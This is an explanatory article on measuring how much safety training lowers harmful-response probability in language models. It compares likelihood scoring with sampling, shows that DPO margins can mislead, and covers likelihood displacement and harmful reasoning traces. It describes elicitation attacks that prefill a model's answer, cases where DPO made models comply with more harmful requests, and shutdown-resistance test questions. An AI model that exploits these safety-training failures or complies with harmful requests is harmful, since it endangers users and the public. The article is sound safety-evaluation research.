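# Measuring how much safety training lowers the likelihood of harmful responses

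## How a language model assigns probability to a response, and what safety training changes

A language model is a neural network that produces text by assigning probabilities to what could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests for help with things like fraud and weapons. *Safety training* is the part of this further training that aims to make harmful answers less likely. It almost never makes them impossible, so researchers measure how much it lowers their probability. Some compute the probability of a fixed harmful text before and after the training. Others collect many answers from the model and count the harmful ones. The two methods often give very different numbers.

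### Tokens, products and logarithms

A model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After "all" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" gets 0.77. The probability that the next two words are "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

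The same multiplication works for a response of any length. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as a product over the tokens of the response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x is the prompt, y is the response, y_t is its t-th token, and y_{<t} is all the response tokens before y_t. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every response has a positive probability. Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful response arbitrarily close to zero, but not to zero. In practice, some sampling rules discard very improbable tokens, so the model never generates responses that depend on them.

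Suppose the prompt is "Is it fine to drive home drunk?" and the response is "Yes." The response has three tokens: the word "Yes", the full stop, and a special token that ends the answer. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 before safety training, the whole response has a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.08. If training changes the three probabilities to 0.001, 0.40 and 0.80, the product falls to 0.00032, making the response 250 times less likely.

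Real responses have hundreds of tokens, so the product of their probabilities is inconveniently small. A 300-token text in which every token had a probability of 0.8 would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the *nat*, the example is −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −2.53 before training and −6.91 − 0.92 − 0.22 = −8.05 after. The log probability falls by 5.52 nats, 5.30 of which come from the first token. Dividing by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, converts nats to orders of magnitude, so the fall is 2.4 orders of magnitude, the same factor of 250 as before.

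| Fall in log-probability | Probability afterwards | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 95% of its former value | 0.02 |
| 0.69 nats | one half | 0.3 |
| 2.30 nats | one tenth | 1 |
| 10 nats | about 1/22,000 | 4.3 |
| 23 nats | about 1/10,000,000,000 | 10 |

### Scoring a text and sampling one

There are two ways to get such numbers out of a model. The first is *teacher forcing*, in which the researcher supplies the whole text and reads off the probability of each token given the text's earlier tokens, whether or not the model would have produced those earlier tokens itself. The name comes from training, where the procedure is standard. The usual training loss at each position is minus the log-probability of the correct next word (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025), so scoring a harmful text is the same computation as training on it, without the step that changes the model.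 Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that scoring a specific output takes only a single pass through the network.

In *sampling*, the model draws a token from its distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats until the answer ends. Greedy decoding is a variant that takes the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. A *judge*, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels the answer as harmful or not. Jones and colleagues note that each answer gives only a yes or a no, even though the underlying probability is continuous. To estimate a probability of one in 10,000 this way, a researcher needs tens of thousands of answers to the same prompt.

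Teacher forcing can make a model predict the next token after text that it would hardly ever sample itself. In the drunk-driving example, the safety-trained model still gives the full stop a probability of 0.40 after "Yes", but it starts only one in a thousand answers with "Yes".

### Terms for comparing two models

To measure how much safety training lowers a probability, we compare the *safety-trained model* with a *reference model*, such as the checkpoint from just before safety training. Two different probabilities can be lower in the safety-trained model than in the reference model.

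*Text likelihood* is the probability a model assigns to one particular response, given a prompt. It is the 0.08 in the example. *Harm probability* is the probability that a response sampled from the model for a given prompt is harmful. It adds up the text likelihoods of all the harmful responses:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, h(y; x)$$

where h is 1 if the judge deems the response harmful and 0 otherwise. "Yes." contributes 0.08 to this sum, but so do "Sure, if you take the back roads" and a vast number of other bad answers, each with its own small share. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the same quantity under the name "query-risk". Jones and colleagues use "elicitation probability", for any behaviour and not just harm.

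The *log-ratio* of a text is its log-probability under the safety-trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. For "Yes." it is −5.52 nats. The *reduction factor* is the probability before training divided by the probability after it, which is 250 here. Reduction factors for text likelihood and harm probability can differ widely, so a reduction factor is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it refers to.

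The source of the scored text also matters. *On-policy text* is a response sampled from one of the two models being compared, and researchers have to specify which one. *Off-policy text* comes from a human writer or some other model. Papers on training use these terms slightly differently. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes off-policy data, which a different model generated, from "offline" data, which sit in a fixed dataset.

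### Three kinds of safety training

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, it uses teacher forcing to raise the average log-probability of the tokens in a set of demonstrations. For safety, the demonstrations are harmful requests paired with refusals. Harmful responses do not appear in the loss and lose probability only because the probabilities must add up to one. This indirect effect can be enough to make a model refuse most harmful requests. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, fine-tuned a small Brazilian-Portuguese model on 1,539 refusals, mixed with 280 helpful answers to benign requests and 1,700 general examples. On 218 harmful requests outside the training set, the refusal rate rose from roughly 1–3% to 97.2%.

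*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. People compare pairs of its responses, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The language model then generates responses, and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher reward. A penalty keeps it near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, which is just the average log-ratio over the model's own responses. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

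$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where r is the reward and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. So if two responses to the same prompt differ by one point of reward, their log-ratios should differ by 1/β nats. At β = 0.1, a common setting, that is 10 nats. Actual training need not reach this optimum, but the formula gives a sense of how easily a modest penalty on harmful answers turns into several orders of magnitude.

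*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the formula above into the standard model of pairwise preferences. Z(x) cancels, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from a dataset of pairs, each with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

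The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's log-ratio rises above the rejected one's. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In safety training the rejected response is typically a harmful answer, so DPO, unlike SFT, acts directly on harmful texts. But because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, chosen responses can lose probability too.

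### What the logged rewards mean

DPO matters for measurement because its training software reports log-ratios as it runs, under the name "rewards". Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used training library, defines the reward of a response as β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the model in training and under the reference model. The "margin" is the average reward of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the log-probabilities in the DPO loss are, in practice, sums over all the tokens of a response, so rewards and margins describe whole responses.

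Dividing a logged margin by β converts it back to nats. A margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1 is 10 nats, which means the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are about 22,000 times higher than under the reference model. At β = 0.5, the same margin is 2 nats, or a factor of about seven. Margins from runs with different β therefore can't be compared directly.

It is tempting to read a large margin as a large fall in harmful behavior, and Hugging Face tells users that a rising margin indicates a model that is "improving and generating better responses over time". Menezes and colleagues have a clear counterexample. Before settling on SFT, they had tried DPO on an earlier generation of their model, with pairs that the model itself had generated: a good refusal against a harmful answer. At β = 0.1 the margin reached 1.03, and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly. It then refused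 0 of 16 harmful requests from outside the training set. (Sixteen is a small number, and a true refusal rate as high as 17% could produce this result by bad luck. But 10.3 nats is a change of about 30,000-fold, which sounds like it should do better than that.)

Most of the explanation is also in their log. The average reward was +0.85 for the chosen responses, so it was −0.18 for the rejected ones. The log-probability of the refusals had risen by 8.5 nats, while that of the harmful answers had fallen by only 1.8 nats, which made them about one-sixth as likely as before. Most of the gap therefore came from refusals becoming more likely, presumably from a level so low that even a 5,000-fold rise left them rare. Menezes and colleagues add that the margin compares two specific texts under teacher forcing, whereas the first token the model generates on its own largely determines whether it complies.

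### Why measure the fall

One reason to measure the probability of harmful responses is to compare training methods. Two methods can both produce models that refuse every request in a standard test, but those models can still differ greatly in how likely they are to give a harmful response.

Another is scale. Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, while Jones and colleagues put the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. On average the model gives one harmful answer a day, and a test of ordinary size would probably miss it. Most real messages are harmless, but if one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily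 messages were a harmful request (an invented share), and each such request had a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, ChatGPT would still give about 250 harmful answers a day.

Log-probabilities and large samples can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training, 313 harmful requests. When the model gave one greedy answer per request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% had produced at least one. If further training cut the probability of a harmful answer to each request from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a test that sampled one answer to each of 313 requests would most likely find no harmful answers before or after the training, and so would miss the hundredfold improvement.

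Published figures for the fall in likelihood differ widely, and the same training can correctly be reported as a fall of a few percent or of eleven orders of magnitude. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) applied ordinary DPO to Pythia-410M, a small open model, using human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of the rejected responses (not all of them harmful) fell by 26.35 nats, which is a fall in probability of more than eleven orders of magnitude. Averaged over the tokens of a 500-token response, the same fall would be about 0.05 nats per token, or about 5% in per-token probability. If someone had counted harmful answers instead, the result of Menezes and colleagues suggests that the count might not have changed at all.

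## The probability of one harmful text and the probability of any harmful answer

The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of the likelihoods of all harmful texts, so the likelihood of any one of them is a lower bound. If a model gives one dangerous answer a probability of 1%, then at least 1% of its answers to that prompt are harmful. For answers of normal length, the bound is too low to be very useful. The 300-token text in the earlier example has a likelihood of about 10⁻²⁹, and 10²⁶ such texts would together have a probability of only one in a thousand.

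A fall in the likelihood of one text does not determine how the sum changes. Eliminating that 300-token text would directly lower the harm probability by 10⁻²⁹. Training may well have lowered the probabilities of its paraphrases too, since the network uses the same weights for all texts. But those probabilities may also have stayed the same or risen, and the score of the one text would be the same in each case.

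### How the two reduction factors are related

There is an exact relation between text likelihoods and the change in harm probability. Write π_s for the safety-trained model, π_r for the reference model, and H_s and H_r for their harm probabilities on a prompt x. Multiplying and dividing each term of H_s by π_r(y|x), and then dividing the whole sum by H_r, gives

$$\frac{H_s(x)}{H_r(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x),\; y \text{ harmful}}\left[\frac{\pi_s(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right]$$

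The fraction of the harm probability that remains after training is the average of a likelihood ratio over harmful answers sampled from the reference model. Each answer's ratio is its likelihood after training divided by its likelihood before training.

This has to be an average of ratios, because averaging log-ratios exaggerates the fall. Suppose that 99 of every 100 harmful answers from the reference model become a million times less likely, and the remaining one keeps its old likelihood. The average log-ratio is −13.7 nats, which corresponds to a reduction factor of about 870,000, but the harm probability has fallen only a hundredfold.

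In practice, the average can also miss harmful answers that training makes more likely. Suppose the reference model gives some harmful answer once in a billion samples and the safety-trained model gives it once in a thousand. This answer matters a great deal for the harm probability after training, but a researcher who samples from the reference model will almost never see it.

### Harmful according to whom

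The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how answers are judged, while the probability of one particular text does not. A common shortcut is to count refusals and treat everything else as harmful. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this shortcut with a stricter judge by putting 100 harmful requests to each of several models trained with DPO. A keyword test, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful even if it would be useless to a criminal, flagged 90% of answers from one version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, gave the top rating to only 4%.

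Errors of this kind matter more as harmful answers become rarer. When Menezes and colleagues tested their final model, which they had trained with SFT to refuse, an automatic check flagged 6 of 218 answers as non-refusals. They read all six and found that four were refusals in wording the check did not recognize, and only one was a real safety failure. The average probability of harm over these prompts was therefore about 0.5%, not 2.8%. This error by itself would make a reduction factor computed from the automatic check six times too small.

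### Three stand-ins for a dangerous answer

Jones and colleagues had to choose between these quantities when they studied how likely a model was to give useful information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, they wrote a short target sentence containing a key fact and marked the word that carried the information. Another model generated 100,000 requests meant to draw out the fact, and the researchers discarded those that contained the marked word. They used three measures of how likely a request was to succeed.

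| Measure | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact target sentence | One pass through the network | May not reflect the real chance of useful instructions |
| Probability of the key word, given the request and the target sentence up to that word | One pass through the network | Requires an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer |
| Share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere | Many complete answers per request | Expensive |

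The probability of one exact sentence leaves out every other way of conveying the same fact. Jones and colleagues give the example of a sentence that names the same two ingredients in the opposite order, which is just as useful to an attacker but contributes nothing to the score. Sampling answers and checking them for a key word comes closest to what they wanted to measure, but it's still a proxy, because it would count a refusal that mentions the word as a success and miss a useful answer that avoids it.

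The probability of the exact sentence can be far lower than that of its key word, and never higher, because the key word's probability is one of its factors. Suppose the model gives the words before the key word a joint probability of 10⁻⁶, the key word a probability of 0.6, and the rest of the sentence a probability of 0.1. The sentence then has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸. If safety training makes the opening words a thousand times less likely and changes nothing else, the probability of the sentence falls a thousandfold and that of the key word stays the same. Both numbers are correct, because the model has become much less likely to produce that sentence for an attacker who can only send requests, but behaves as before for one who can write the beginning of the answer.

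Published figures allow a rough comparison of the two probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability that any request in a large set would reach. For exact sentences, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but the average absolute error was below 0.02, so most of these probabilities must be small. For sampled answers, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, with an average absolute error of 0.12 or 0.17 (the paper gives both figures), so the highest probabilities must often have been 0.1 or more. The sampled answers came from a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and partly from different requests, so the comparison is far from controlled. Jones and colleagues also switched to key words to study requests that succeed with a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, because the probabilities of full outputs tend to be small.

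They used exact sentences and key words for most of their experiments because sampling answers takes more computation. In the sampling experiment, they drew 100 answers per request, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten requests had produced the key word. For 10,000 requests, sampling means generating at least a million answers, while scoring a sentence takes 10,000 passes through the network.

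### Large margins without more refusals

The DPO run of Menezes and colleagues described earlier shows that the likelihood of particular texts can change greatly without a matching change in behavior. The margin came to 10.3 nats, 8.5 of them from making particular refusals more likely, but the model still refused none of the 16 test requests.

The conversion to nats assumes that the logged rewards describe whole responses. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* calls them a "mean difference" in log-probability, which one could misread as a mean over tokens. Menezes and colleagues use TRL's name for the metric, so they probably used its definition too. A mean over tokens would also be hard to believe, because the model itself generated these refusals. For them to gain 8.5 nats per token, their tokens would have to start with a typical probability below one in 4,900.

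A refusal can become 5,000 times more likely without the model refusing more often if the gain is in the later tokens. For example, if the first token of a 30-token refusal has a probability of 0.001 and the other 29 tokens go from 0.60 to 0.80 each, the refusal's log-probability rises by 8.3 nats, but the model still starts only one answer in a thousand with that first token. Menezes and colleagues don't report probabilities by token, so this explanation of their result is a guess, but it fits their diagnosis that the first freely generated token decides the outcome.

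Besides the 16 requests, the researchers tried four prompts from the training data, and the generated answers had not changed for those either. An earlier round, with half the learning rate and only 24 training steps, had changed almost nothing by any measure. After it, the margin was about 0.006, or 0.06 nats, and the model ranked 56% of the pairs correctly. The longer round, with 153 steps, greatly changed the likelihoods of the training texts but did not change the answers.

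In that run, both responses in each pair were on-policy text from the model before DPO. The team also made two attempts with off-policy text:

- Before the on-policy run, they took pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a large Portuguese text collection. They report that the model over-optimized and did not improve.
- For the second generation of the model, they used about 28,400 ready-made pairs of harmless and harmful responses, along with another public preference dataset. This did not make the model safe either.

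Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to a strong prior tendency to comply combined with a small dataset. That explanation is plausible for the on-policy run but weaker for the last attempt, which had far more preference pairs than the 1,539 refusals that later sufficed for SFT.

These were all small models from one team, but the pattern also appears elsewhere in a less extreme form. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 prompts but responses from different sources. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. When the model being trained wrote both and a reward model picked the better one, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

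A near-zero loss implies a large margin. A loss of 0.01 on a pair corresponds to a margin of 4.6, which would be 46 nats at β = 0.1. Judged by the training log, the models trained on GPT-4o's responses should have been much safer. They were much worse:

| Model | Harmful answers, GPT-4o's responses chosen | Harmful answers, model's own responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 16% |
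| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 29% |

The researchers attribute this to the model learning to distinguish GPT-4o's responses from its own. A simple linear classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly, so the model could reduce the loss by favoring GPT-4o's style, whether or not it learned anything about harm. The researchers could not identify the features involved. In a related setup, where the chosen responses came from the original dataset, 51% of answers were harmful. Matching the lengths of the responses changed this to 49%, matching their relevance to the prompt to 53%, and cleaning up the formatting to 60%.

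Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, also found a larger margin alongside worse safety. They sorted 20,000 preference pairs by how much more the prompt told the model about one response than about the other, and trained on each half separately. Training on the half with the larger imbalance produced a larger margin but a less safe model, by 1.28% on one safety test and 4% on another for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These differences are small enough to be noise, so I would not put much weight on them alone, but they are no evidence that a larger margin makes a model safer.

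### When harmful answers become more common

In the experiments so far, DPO widened the gap between two sets of texts but did too little for safety. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can also increase the number of harmful requests a model complies with, even when every training pair is meant to teach refusal.

In one experiment, researchers started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two open models that already refused most harmful requests. They sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained each model on its own responses with direct preference optimization (DPO), using 85% of the prompts. Llama's refusal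 rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. Llama's share of answers that were not refusals therefore rose from 25.6% to 66.6%, a "reduction factor" of about 0.4.

The problem came from pairs of responses that were too similar. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then raised the probability of one refusal relative to the other, but both became less likely in the process, so other responses became more likely. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*.

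In a simpler experiment, OLMo-1B, another small open model, was trained on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training (averaged over ten runs), and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. The model scores each token by how well the token's vector matches the model's internal state. Training on the pair moves this state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and what is left can point toward "Yes".

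The researchers also trained on subsets of the SORRY-Bench pairs. The refusal rate fell when both responses in every pair were refusals. It also fell when neither response was a refusal, which is perhaps the clearest case of text likelihood and harm probability moving in opposite directions. The preferred responses lost log-probability on average, and the rejected ones must have lost even more, because the loss can only shrink if the gap widens. Scoring those compliant texts before and after training would have shown that they had become less likely, even though the model was complying more often.

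Several changes prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response. They also tried using human-labeled responses from various models, and keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses were most distinct by a measure computed from the network's internal states. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. So DPO doesn't always cause likelihood displacement, but a researcher who looks only at the loss or the margin can't tell whether it has happened.

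### Reasoning models

Many recent models write a *reasoning trace*, a stretch of working text, before they give an answer. This makes even the likelihood of a single answer hard to compute. The model can arrive at the same answer a after any trace z, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all traces:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

Teacher forcing gives π(a|x,z) for one trace that the researcher supplies. Leaving the trace empty gives the likelihood of the answer in a situation that may never occur in use. A better approach is to sample traces from the model, score the answer after each, and average the probabilities. But the average can depend almost entirely on rare traces. Suppose one trace in 1,000 ends in a plan to comply, and a particular harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ after such a trace and 10⁻⁶⁰ after any other. The true likelihood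 of the answer is about 10⁻²³. A researcher who samples 100 traces has about a 90% chance of drawing none of the rare ones, and will then report 10⁻⁶⁰, which is too low by 37 orders of magnitude.

The trace can also be harmful. A model may work out the details of a dangerous procedure in its trace and then decline to share them in its answer. With open models, the user can usually read the trace, so the refusal doesn't withhold those details. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three events: a harmful final answer, harm in either the trace or the answer when a judge reads them separately, and harm in the complete output when a judge reads both together. Each event has a different probability for the same model.

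They measured the difference on Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Each model gave one greedy response to each of 1,636 harmful requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses. The last column of the table is the rate without reasoning plus the paired increase they report.

| Qwen3 size | Harmful answer, reasoning off | Harmful answer, reasoning on | Harmful trace | Harmful trace or answer |
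|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% | about 57% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% | about 45% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% | about 23% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% | about 23% |

Counting harmful traces as well as harmful answers raises the measured rate by roughly four percentage points at every model size. For the 8B model, the rise in harmful answers alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), but the rise in harmful traces or answers was clearly significant. A comparison before and after safety training therefore has to use the same reasoning setting and the same definition of harm, or a change of setting could be mistaken for an effect of training.

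Some reasoning models reach their output limit before they give an answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the requests in one test set, and 18.3% of those answers were harmful. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, but as Latif and colleagues point out, a missing answer isn't a refusal. Judges also add noise to the measurements. In another test of the same model, the judge found 16.6% of final answers harmful, but only 15.4% of complete outputs, even though each complete output contains the final answer.

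### The case for scoring texts

One reason to score fixed texts despite these problems is that it takes less computation than sampling. Jones and colleagues could study 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances because each score took a single pass. Sampling even 100 answers per request would have meant generating 190 million answers.

Scores are also more repeatable. The same model, prompt and text give the same log-probability every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines, and no judge is needed. Counts of harmful answers can be unstable. Latif and colleagues twice ran a greedy evaluation of the same set of models with the same recorded settings. In one run, a version of VibeThinker-3B that they had fine-tuned for safety with reinforcement learning had a harmful response rate 3.0 percentage points higher than the original model's. In the other, its rate was 5.5 points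 lower. Even with greedy decoding, which is meant to be deterministic, a tiny numerical difference can change one token, and the rest of the response can then change too. For their main results, Latif and colleagues switched to eight sampled responses per prompt.

Text likelihood can also track probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. If training lowers the probability of a dangerous sentence from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵, teacher forcing will show a fall of 6.9 nats in its log-probability. With sampling, a researcher would need trillions of answers just to find the sentence a few times before training. Likelihood scores are therefore useful for checking whether training has changed the probability of particular texts, for example while a run is still in progress.

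A high text likelihood, unlike a low one, is enough to show that there is a problem. If a safety-trained model gives a harmful sentence a probability of 5%, its harm probability is at least 5%, so no sampling is needed.

In some tests the two probabilities are practically the same. Jones and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions about topics such as resisting a shutdown, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable option. The answer is a single letter, so one pass is enough to compute the probability of the unacceptable option's letter, which is practically the whole probability of a harmful answer. But this is a narrower question, and they note that a model's choice between two prepared options may not reflect what it does when it can respond freely.

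## Whose harmful texts are scored

Teacher forcing requires harmful texts to score. A researcher can sample them from the reference model, the safety-trained model, or another model, or collect them from people. Depending on the source, the average fall in log-probability for the same pair of models can be far larger or far smaller than the true fall in harm probability, or have the wrong sign.

### Harmful answers from the two models

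For a given prompt, the probability of a harmful text y under the reference model is H_r × R(y), where H_r is the harm probability and R(y) is the share of the reference model's harmful answers that consist of exactly this text. Under the safety-trained model it is H_s × S(y). Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_s(y)} = \log\frac{H_r}{H_s} + \log\frac{R(y)}{S(y)}$$

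The left side is the log reduction of this text, which is its log-ratio with the sign flipped. The first term on the right is the log reduction in harm probability, which is the number researchers usually want and is the same for every text. The second term is an error that varies by text. It is positive if the text makes up a smaller share of the harmful answers after training than before.

The average size of the error is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence). For two distributions P and Q, it is defined as

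$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the number of nats by which a text drawn from P is, on average, more probable under P than under Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Averaging the log reduction over harmful answers from each model in turn gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim R}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_s(y)}\right] = \log\frac{H_r}{H_s} + \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,S)$$

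$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_s(y)}\right] = \log\frac{H_r}{H_s} - \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R)$$

Scoring harmful answers from the reference model overstates how much safety training lowers the likelihood of harmful responses, because training has since suppressed many of those answers. Scoring harmful answers from the safety-trained model understates the drop, because most of them are answers that training failed to suppress.

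Suppose that a model can give only two harmful answers to some prompt, A and B:

| | Text A | Text B | Any harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Probability after training | 0.00009 | 0.005 | 0.00509 |
| Reduction factor | 1,000 | 2 | 19.6 |

Before training, nine in ten harmful answers are A. The log reductions are 6.91 nats for A and 0.69 for B, so the average over the reference model's harmful answers is 0.9 × 6.91 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 6.29 nats. This gives a reduction factor of about 537, which is 27 times the true factor. After training, 98.2% of harmful answers are B, so the average over the safety-trained model's harmful answers is 0.80 nats. This gives a factor of about 2.2, and the true factor is nearly nine times larger.

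Averaging the probability ratios themselves, as in the identity from the previous section, avoids the error. Over the reference model's harmful answers, the average of "after" divided by "before" is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509, and 1/0.0509 is 19.6, the correct answer. This is a simple case of importance sampling. The estimate depends heavily on B, which makes up a tenth of the samples but contributes 98% of the sum. A researcher who draws 20 harmful answers has a 12% chance of getting no B, and would then report a factor of 1,000.

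A researcher who has harmful answers from both models knows that the true log reduction lies between the two averages. In this example the range runs from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 537, which is too wide to be much use. Collecting harmful answers from the safety-trained model also takes many more samples, since only about one answer in 200 is harmful after training, compared with one in ten before.

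The errors are likely to be much larger for real answers, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response while the reduction in harm probability does not. If training shifts the wording of harmful answers by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over 300 tokens is 15 nats. The reference model's harmful answers would then appear to have become three million times less likely even if the harm probability had not changed. A doubling of the harm probability is a change of only 0.69 nats, so it would be easy to miss. This is how compliant answers could lose probability in Razin and colleagues' experiments while the models complied more often.

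A small average fall in the log-likelihood of the reference model's harmful answers is more informative than a large one, because the overall log-probability of a harmful answer can't have fallen by more than that average. In the on-policy DPO run of Menezes and colleagues, for example, the average fall was 1.8 nats, which suggests that the probability of harm on the training prompts fell by a factor of six at most.

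### Texts by other models and by people

If the texts come from a third source q, the average log reduction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_s(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_s) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

Harm probability does not appear in this formula. The average measures how much farther training has moved the model from the source of the texts, for whatever reason. In the example, a collection consisting only of A would give a reduction factor of 1,000, and one consisting only of B would give a factor of 2. A collection with 37% A would happen to give the right factor, but identifying that percentage requires already knowing the harm probabilities.

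The measured change can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a person writes a third harmful text, C, whose probability rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² during safety training. C has become a hundred million times more likely, but it is still so rare that the harm probability has fallen 19.6-fold, as before.

Texts from another model also share that model's style. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on one type of response at a time and recorded how the probabilities of other types changed. Training on one ChatGPT text strongly affected the probabilities of other ChatGPT texts, even when their meanings were very different. The researchers suspect that a model's favorite phrases act as a fingerprint. If ChatGPT wrote the refusals used in safety training, harmful texts by ChatGPT might gain probability from the shared style, making the measured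 fall too small. If ChatGPT wrote the rejected responses, the measured fall might be too large.

Texts by many different people don't have a single fingerprint of this kind, but they are often further from anything either model would write. Both KL divergences are then large, and the measured fall is a small difference between them. For instance, if they are 270 and 250 nats, the fall is 20 nats, and a change in how the model formats its answers could plausibly shift that difference by several nats.

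### Why DPO pushes down improbable texts

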